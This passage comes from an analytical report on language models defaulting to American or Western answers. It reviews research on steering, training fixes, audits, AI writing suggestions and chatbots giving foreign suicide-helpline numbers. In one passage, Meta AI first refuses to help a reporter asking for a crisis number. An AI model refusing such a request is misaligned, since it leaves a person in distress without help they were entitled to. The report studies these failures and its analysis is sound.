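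Yu and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were correct answers for other countries. A question about family games in China might offer Monopoly or yutnori, a Korean board game. When the models were wrong, their internal attention tended to favour options from countries whose languages have plenty of text. The researchers call this a Western-dominance bias, which is misleading because their high-resource group consists of Algeria, China, Iran, Mexico, Spain, Britain and the United States. The effect on answers was small. Llama chose the high-resource option in 19% of cases and each of the other wrong options in 18% on average. For Qwen, the figures were 20% and 16%.

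Accuracy was lowest for Assam, Azerbaijan, Ethiopia and northern Nigeria, where Llama and Aya showed no statistically clear preference for the high-resource option. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models have learned too little about these cultures for the usual bias to appear, so removing bias would not be enough to improve the answers. The evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with the claim in CultureLens that naming a country can draw out only what a model has learned.

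### Steering internal features

If a model already has the knowledge, changing its internal state should make it use that knowledge without retraining. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* tested this in March 2026. The researchers first removed country names from statements about 22 countries and trained a simple classifier to identify the country from the internal state of Gemma 2 9B. The classifier scored 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. The model's internal state therefore contains a good deal of information about where a custom belongs, but the classifier can't show that the model uses this information when it writes.

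To find what to change, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an internal state into many features, each of which tends to respond to one subject. One feature, for example, responds to olives and olive oil and is active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. For each target country, they took its average features, subtracted the average for the other countries and converted the difference into a vector *v*. They then added it to the internal state *h* while the model was writing:

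$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength.

The researchers summarised the results with a concentration index, which is 0 for an even spread over the 22 countries and higher when a few dominate. With no country in the prompt, the index was 0.333, and 60% of the responses were closest to the United States or the United Kingdom. The index fell to 0.115 when the prompt named a country, 0.051 with steering and 0.045 with both.

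These figures don't measure whether steering removes the default. The 0.333 comes from prompts with no target, while the other three figures pool responses from runs that targeted each of the 22 countries in turn. A model that followed every instruction perfectly would score about 0 on the pooled responses, even if it still assumed the United States when given no target. The index also relies on the same features that steering increases, so some of the fall is almost automatic.

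Better evidence comes from two judge models that compared pairs of texts. They rated the steered text more faithful to the target culture than text from a prompt naming the country in 48% of comparisons, and less faithful in 24%. They also rated its cultural details as rarer in 53% of comparisons, and those from the named prompt as rarer in 17%. These results may somewhat overstate the benefit of steering, because the researchers chose the steering strength for each country by looking for one that beat the named prompt. They also accepted any strength that kept fluency at 5 out of 10 or better, so steering may have made some of the writing less fluent.

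The benefit of steering varied by country. Steering alone beat the named prompt in 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand but only 5 of 25 for Egypt, where it lost 11. When the steered model's prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5. The results for Israel were similar. For these two countries, the vector seems to add relevant detail without clearly identifying the country.

Steering can draw out knowledge that a model does not normally use, even when the prompt does not name a country. But someone still has to choose the target country, so for most purposes steering is another way of naming it. Veselovsky and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts with and without a stated country. These vectors worked across languages and subjects while keeping the variety of ordinary responses. The researchers also found preliminary evidence for a single vector that moves a model towards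 whichever culture goes with the language of the prompt, which might remove the need to choose a country. Leaving that vector on permanently would change the model's default answers, though a French speaker in Mali might get answers about France instead of the United States.

### Sharing knowledge across languages

Developers often want a model to give the same facts in every language. One way to do this is to make its internal states for different languages more similar, but this can make its answers about local culture worse. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) tested four such methods on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in six languages. They measured universal knowledge with a multilingual version of MMLU, and local knowledge with questions from BLEnD, a test of everyday life in different cultures. They removed the country names from the BLEnD questions,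 so the model had to infer the country from the language.

All four methods raised average accuracy on universal knowledge, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, and lowered it on local questions. Rewarding the model for replying in the language of the question raised accuracy on universal knowledge by 1.9 points but caused the largest drop on local questions, 3.4 points. Fine-tuning on English instructions translated into the other languages gained only 0.9 points on universal knowledge but reduced local accuracy the least.

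The most informative method added a vector that pushed the model's internal state towards English, without changing the model's weights. Local accuracy fell even though this can't have erased any knowledge, so a state closer to English can by itself make a model worse at local answers. The drop in accuracy doesn't show how many of the new errors were American answers.

Han and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers for universal knowledge and in deeper layers for local knowledge. Using a separate vector at each depth improved both kinds of answer compared with the four methods alone, although some of the loss remained. Unlike most of the other fixes, this one works on questions that name no country, because it treats each language as belonging to one place. The researchers used Spain for Spanish, so a user in Honduras might get fewer answers that reflect the United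 States and more that reflect Spain.

### Training for local answers and for balance

A fix for the default has to teach a model to favour the local answer when the prompt points to a culture and to show no preference when it does not. *CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained four models to do both. It used pairs of prompts, each with a blank to fill, such as "A representative Korean dessert drink" and "Alone at home, drinking". For every pair, the model scored a local item, such as the Korean rice drink sikhye, and a Western one, such as espresso. Training rewarded a higher score for sikhye than for espresso after the first prompt and equal scores after the second.

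Across ten language settings, the Western item scored higher 43% of the time before training and 24% after it when the prompt contained a cultural cue, where the ideal is close to 0. Without a cue, the average after training was 50.2%, close to the ideal of 50%. General ability fell very little, with the trained Llama model losing at most 0.38 percentage points on five standard tests. Results varied between models. With a cue, the average over five of the languages fell from 42.6% to 10.1% in Mistral but only from 45.3% to 31.7% in Gemma.

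Lee and colleagues also adapted two methods for removing social stereotypes, which try to make a model treat all groups alike. In Llama, one of them lowered the Western share from 47% to 21% for Korean prompts with a cue. But it also lowered the share from 49% to 22% for prompts without a cue, and so created a new default in favour of Korean items.

The 50.2% looks like direct evidence of a balanced default, but the scoring removes much of what would make a default visible. To compare two items, the researchers take the probability of each in context and subtract, on a logarithmic scale, its probability with no context at all:

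$$s(e \mid c) = \log P(e \mid c) - \log P_{\text{original}}(e)$$

Here *e* is the item, *c* is the prompt, and the second term comes from the model before training. Suppose espresso has a probability of 0.002 with no context and 0.004 after "Alone at home, drinking", while sikhye goes from 0.0002 to 0.0004. The two items tie because both probabilities double, even though the model would write "espresso" ten times as often as "sikhye" after that prompt.

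This adjustment is reasonable for measuring a cue's effect, but it subtracts most of the prior that makes a model default to one country. Even before training, the average Western share without a cue was below 50% in all four models for the five languages in the main results, so this measure showed no Western default to correct. Training used a weaker adjustment for prompts without a cue, and may also have made the models' actual answers more balanced. Counting how often the trained models write Western items in ordinary text would show whether it did.

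CoCoA is still the only one of these fixes that explicitly trains a model to show no preference when the prompt gives no reason for one, which is what the potassium question calls for, but its clearest success so far is with prompts that contain a cue. It also treats cues as either present or absent and covers only fill-in-the-blank tasks, so it may not carry over to conversations with subtle hints about the user.

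### Side effects on other countries

Training a model to represent one group better can make it represent another worse. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) showed this with a survey question about the importance of God. Because the question concerns values, the result provides little evidence about everyday facts, but the side effects matter for any attempt to correct a model country by country.

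In one study, researchers asked models to answer as people from 63 groups in China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by country, sex, age and education. They compared the models' answers with those of real respondents, then fine-tuned two models on the five groups each had represented worst. For Bielik, a Polish model, all five groups were American. The training used 1,180 examples of these groups' answers to questions on other subjects and took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

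The distance between Bielik's answers and those of the five American groups fell by 16.8% on average, but it rose by 50.2% for the Chinese groups. The training had pushed Bielik towards higher ratings of religion in general, which brought its answers closer to those of Americans and Slovaks but further from those of the mostly secular Chinese respondents. Afterwards, the five groups that Bielik represented worst were all Chinese. In Qwen3-4B, the same method failed even for the Chinese groups it targeted, whose distance rose by 13.9%, although with only five groups this could be chance.

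Although every prompt named the country, the effects of training still spread to other countries. The average across all groups left out of training showed no significant harm, because gains for Slovak groups offset some of the losses for Chinese groups. A developer who trained a model to mention Kenya more often would therefore need to check every country separately, since an average could hide a new skew.

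### Adding cultural information

Developers can also give a model more information about other countries, either in the prompt or in its training text. In the prompt, relevance matters more than quantity. Yu and colleagues took 20 random items about the right culture from CANDLE, a large collection of cultural facts, and added them to questions from BLEnD. Accuracy fell from 48% to 40% in Llama, from 47% to 27% in Aya and from 46% to 35% in Qwen. Adding the items that Culturescope had drawn from the model's own internal state raised accuracy instead, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Supplying the correct custom in CultureLens helped much more, but those prompts contained exactly the fact the model needed.

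Stepanyan and colleagues built their collection partly to help developers improve models. They took items for 29 countries from Wikidata and had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest up to 300 more for each country and subject. People in nine of the countries then added about 200 new items per subject, naming food, clothing and festivals that online sources often miss. To limit costs, native annotators checked only the 30% of Gemini's suggestions that were least popular in web searches, so errors may remain among the rest.

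They used the collection to measure the skew and did not retrain a model on it, so whether training on it would reduce the skew is unknown. More information would most likely help with cultures that models know little about. It might do much less to change which countries models default to, since models already fail to use much of what they know. Rebalancing the whole pretraining corpus would test the default more directly, but would be far more expensive.

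### Asking which country the user means

A model could also ask the user which country they mean. This needs no access to internal states and no retraining, and the model doesn't have to infer the country from the user's language. No published study appears to have measured how well it works.

The closest evidence comes from Veselovsky and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of their questions about cities and 32% of those about names when no country was stated. Declining is less helpful than asking for the country, but it suggests that a model can detect when a question lacks a location. Their other results suggest that a short reply from the user would often be enough, since one local word removed most of the gap. But asking can do no better than naming the country from the start, and in CultureLens at least a quarter of the answers were still wrong when the country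 was named.

Asking also takes up the user's time. For an emergency number, the model should immediately give the most likely local number, say which country it is for, and then ask where the user is. For most other questions, asking for the user's country would be annoying. Step-by-step reasoning could help the model ask less often when the conversation contains clues about where the user is.

Asking a clarifying question about a universal fact would be a mistake, because no reply could change the answer. Researchers could test this by mixing questions about emergency numbers with questions about potassium and freezing water, then counting how often a model asks for a country in each case. A good model would ask often when the question is about emergency numbers and almost never when it is about potassium or freezing water.

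## Audits of chatbots in use and studies of their users

Whether the skew matters outside the laboratory depends on what ordinary users see and what they do with it. Researchers know much more about what users see than about how they use it.

### Twenty million comparisons between places

*The silicon gaze*, published by Kerche, Zook and Graham in January 2026, reports the results of 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o mini. Each question compared two places, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The questions made 311 kinds of comparison, on subjects including intelligence, bread and political stability. The places included 197 countries, and states, cities and neighbourhoods in a few of them. The prompt required the model to reply with only a name and included the sentence "You have to pick one."

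The researchers asked about every pair of countries in both orders, so comparing all 197 countries on one quality took 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions. A country gained a point for each rival it beat both times and lost a point for each rival that beat it both times. If the two answers disagreed, neither score changed. A country's total could therefore range from −196 to 196.

Asked where people are smarter, ChatGPT placed every high-income country in the top group, along with China and India. Most African countries were in the lowest group, and Chad came last. The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) reports that richer, well-documented regions repeatedly ranked favourably. Kerche and colleagues did not test the link with wealth statistically, and some rankings don't fit it. Iran came first for poetry, Costa Rica came first for "vibes", and Nigeria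 did well for music. These rankings seem to reflect reputation more than income or the amount of text.

Like the potassium experiment, the audit forces the model to name a country, and it handles the order of the options better. But nothing about potassium favours one country over another, whereas a model's training text contains a great deal about which countries are safe and a great deal of prejudice about which people are clever. The model's answers therefore mix its prior with what it has learned about each place. Prominent countries can also do badly. North Korea gets plenty of news coverage, but it came out as the stingiest country and the one with the worst vibes. The audit is therefore good evidence of the reputations a model has absorbed, but weak evidence of its default country.

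The scores also don't show how strong each preference was. Kerche and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, which raises the ratio between two answers' probabilities to the tenth power. A preference of 1.2 to 1 becomes about 6 to 1, and one of 1.5 to 1 becomes about 58 to 1. Chad could therefore have come last because of many slight preferences against it or many strong ones.

Ordinary users would seldom see such rankings. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT on its website for the best country in the world, it discussed several criteria and listed several countries, though all were rich and most were Western. The 20.3 million answers came through the API, which developers use to connect their software to the model. The researchers argue that the API is part of how people experience ChatGPT. Their argument is fair for a company that uses the model to score cities for investment, but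 much weaker for someone chatting about holidays.

### Writing with AI suggestions

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) at Cornell University recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one about a favourite food, one about a celebrity, one about a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. While writing, 65 of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

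The first food suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, the first festival was always Christmas, and the first celebrity was Western in all but one case. Sushi is not Western, but it fits the prominence of Japan in CROQ. In an early check, the model defaulted to Western suggestions whether or not the researchers told it to "Give American suggestions". It switched to Indian suggestions once the text included an Indian context.

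Suggestions made Indian and American essays more similar in meaning, raising their similarity score from 0.48 to 0.54. A simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country 91% of the time without suggestions and 84% with them. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, compared with 55% for always guessing "Indian". The emails were not about food or festivals, so suggestions changed more than the choice of subject. Suggestions also moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than they moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing, though both effects were small.

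Essays also became more alike within each country, and the model wrote about half the text in the assisted Indian essays. Some of the convergence must therefore come from everyone using the same model. A third group, given suggestions from a model steered towards India, would have shown how much the Western slant added.

The essays give some idea of what was lost. One Indian participant who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while one who had suggestions wrote of sweets, new clothes and "happiness and warmth". Sushi was the favourite food in three of 36 assisted Indian essays and none of 24 unassisted ones. Among Indian participants, 54% chose an Indian public figure without suggestions and 44% did with them. With groups this small, either difference could be due to chance, and Agarwal and colleagues treat them as only a possible sign of changing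 preferences.

The evidence on writing time is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Suggestions cut the average time per piece by 35% for Indians (from 278 to 180 seconds) and 30% for Americans (from 232 to 161 seconds), and the two reductions did not differ significantly. The researchers still conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians had a lower writing speed per accepted suggestion. That measure divides a person's overall writing speed, including the words they typed unaided, by the number of suggestions they accepted. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, one who accepts two suggestions scores 0.2 and one who accepts four scores 0.1. Indians accepted more suggestions, so their lower score doesn't necessarily mean that each suggestion helped them less.

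A second argument, that Indians had to edit the suggestions more often, also looks weak. Indians edited them in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%, but the significance test was run on 100 resamples of the same data as if they were new data. The spread of those resamples implies a margin of error larger than the difference. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that suggestions change how Indians write, but very little evidence that they save Indians less time than Americans.

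### Stories that local readers judged

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 540 stories in English and 13 Indian languages, set in named Indian cities, towns and villages. Then 108 people from 71 regions each read five stories set in a place they knew well. They found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories and an average of 5.4 per story.

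The 88% covers more than culture, because the seven categories include spelling, grammar and plot holes. In English stories, cultural inaccuracy was the most common problem, at 0.8 per story. Stories in the languages with the least text had about four times as many problems as English ones, and the most common were mistakes in the language itself. Only one person judged each story. The study also had no stories about American towns for Americans to judge, so it can't show that models represent India less accurately than the United States. But within India, stories set in the smallest places contained about one more misrepresentation than those set in big cities.

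A model can also get a low mistake count by writing stories with few cultural details. Llama 3.3 made the fewest mistakes per story (3.5), but it mentioned only 46 culturally specific things, such as dishes or rituals. Gemini made slightly more mistakes (3.9) but mentioned 87.

Bhagat and colleagues turned mistakes in the models' stories into 1,683 separate questions. One story had put the statue of Paona Brajabashi, a hero of Manipur, in the wrong place, so one question was about the statue's location. On average, the models got 77% right in English and 60% in Indian languages. In English, they did about as well on questions drawn from their own stories, so they could often answer correctly about facts they had got wrong in a story. About 43% of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, which makes guessing easier, but guessing can't account for a score that high.

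This fits the finding that models leave much of their local knowledge unused. It also shows that naming the country is a limited remedy, because every prompt had named the place. A direct question about a statue points the model to the one fact it needs, while a 1,000-word story requires dozens of facts, with no instruction to check them.

### Wrong crisis numbers

The best-documented errors that could clearly cause harm involve suicide helplines. In late 2025, a reporter in London told several chatbots that he was thinking of hurting himself and asked for a number to call. According to Hart's *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, ChatGPT and Gemini gave British crisis lines at once. Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI pointed him to American ones, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI first refused to help, then offered resources for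 Florida.

A larger test covered 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that 23 suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave phone numbers for another country. Most of the wrong numbers were American, according to *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, published by the researchers' own university, Wroclaw Medical University. Even after the researchers told the apps the location, only slightly more than half gave the right number.

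In these tests, chatbots gave out useless numbers. The people asking were reporters and researchers, so the tests are not evidence that anyone came to harm. Clinicians do predict harm, and their prediction is credible. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist, told Hart that people in acute distress may give up when a number doesn't work, or take it as further proof that things are hopeless.

In medicine and law, the triage study and *WildSEEK* both found that assumptions about location can affect the advice models give. Neither study followed patients or clients who acted on the advice, so they can't show how often it causes harm.

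A wrong number can also come from the app rather than the language model. The co-founder of Earkick, a mental health app that gave Hart only American numbers, said its web version would have defaulted to US contacts when no location was given. If a developer has written that default into the app, retraining the model would not change it.

### Bare prompts and finished products

Most of the experiments on default countries send a model a question without the location, settings or earlier conversation that an app might supply, so their results may not hold for the finished product. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five models, 100 times each through the consumer website and 100 times through the API. For the riskiest questions, the models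 gave direct answers 4.6% of the time through the websites and 24.8% through the API. The study did not examine the effect of location.

For helplines, bare prompts probably overstate the American default in ChatGPT and Gemini, since both gave Hart the right numbers for whichever country his connection appeared to come from. But Claude and Meta AI had given him American resources, even though both could tell where he was when he asked. Bare prompts may be quite realistic for the many small apps that use a model through an API and pass on nothing about the user's location.

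OpenAI has published rules on adapting its models to different countries. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the models should behave, does not allow localisation to override its more binding principles, except to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) adds that localisation may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". The company is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

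These rules seem designed mainly to stop a government or customer from bending the facts. They suit facts that are the same everywhere, such as plants needing potassium. The correct emergency number depends on where the user is, so giving someone in Tallinn the Estonian number is accurate. OpenAI also promises that ChatGPT users will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Giving someone in London an American helpline would break that promise. For Google and Anthropic, the only evidence here is how their products behaved in Hart's test. Anthropic did not reply to his request for comment.

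Using a person's location raises privacy questions. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child-safety experts wanted chatbots to offer young people concrete resources, but some pointed out that recommending a nearby clinic requires knowing where the child is. Recommending a national helpline requires knowing only the country, which reveals far less than a street or town.

### Who is most exposed

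In CROQ, most responses named a country where the language of the question is official. A question in Korean or Hebrew strongly suggests where the user lives, but English gives almost no such clue, since the same question could come from Nairobi, Mumbai or Manchester. The language of the question therefore helps English speakers outside the United States the least. French speakers in Mali and Spanish speakers in Honduras have a similar problem, though the model may name France or Mexico instead of their own country.

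Writing in English also has an advantage, because models usually answer factual questions better in it. In *TALES*, models answered questions about India more accurately in English than in Indian languages. A user in Chennai who writes in Tamil gives the model a better clue to the setting but may get a less accurate answer. Asking in English and naming India would probably work best, but users may not think to do so.

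Some users can't easily give a model more context or correct its answers. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people can't instruct an autocomplete tool as they can a chatbot, so its only context is what they have already typed. A person in crisis may not have the patience to correct a wrong number, and a newcomer to a country may not notice that a number or rule is wrong.

### Whether an American answer is a reasonable guess

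If many users are American, an American answer might be the best guess when the model knows nothing else. Testing this requires each country's share of users, and good figures are hard to find. OpenAI publishes a map that ranks countries by messages per person, which doesn't show their share of the total. Airefs puts the United States at 18.0% of ChatGPT's visits in October 2026, India at 10.4% and Brazil at 5.8%. These are rough estimates of web traffic from a company with a commercial interest. The order of the first two is probably right, since TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* reports 100 million weekly users in India out of about 800 million worldwide, second to the United States.

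On these figures, a model that assumed every user was American would be wrong about four times in five. The guess is better for questions in English. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly write in another language. Suppose that 45% mainly write in English and that all American users are among them. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{US} \mid \text{English}) = \frac{P(\text{English} \mid \text{US})\,P(\text{US})}{P(\text{English})} = \frac{1 \times 0.18}{0.45} = 0.40$$

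Americans would be the largest group of English-language users but not a majority. They would be a majority only if fewer than 36% of all users wrote mainly in English. OpenAI found that relative growth was fastest in Africa and Asia, so the American share may be shrinking.

Answering for the user's most likely country doesn't always give the best answer. If 40% of the people asking in English for an oven temperature are American, and no other country has a larger share, Celsius is still the better default because it suits most of the other 60%. Some mistakes are also worse than others. An American who gets a temperature in Celsius has to convert it, but a Kenyan who gets an American helpline may reach nobody.

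The number of American users does not justify giving American answers in other languages, or choosing the United States when a fact is true everywhere. Very few people who write to a chatbot in Korean or Italian live in the United States, yet in LocQA American answers were far more common in such languages than coincidence would explain.
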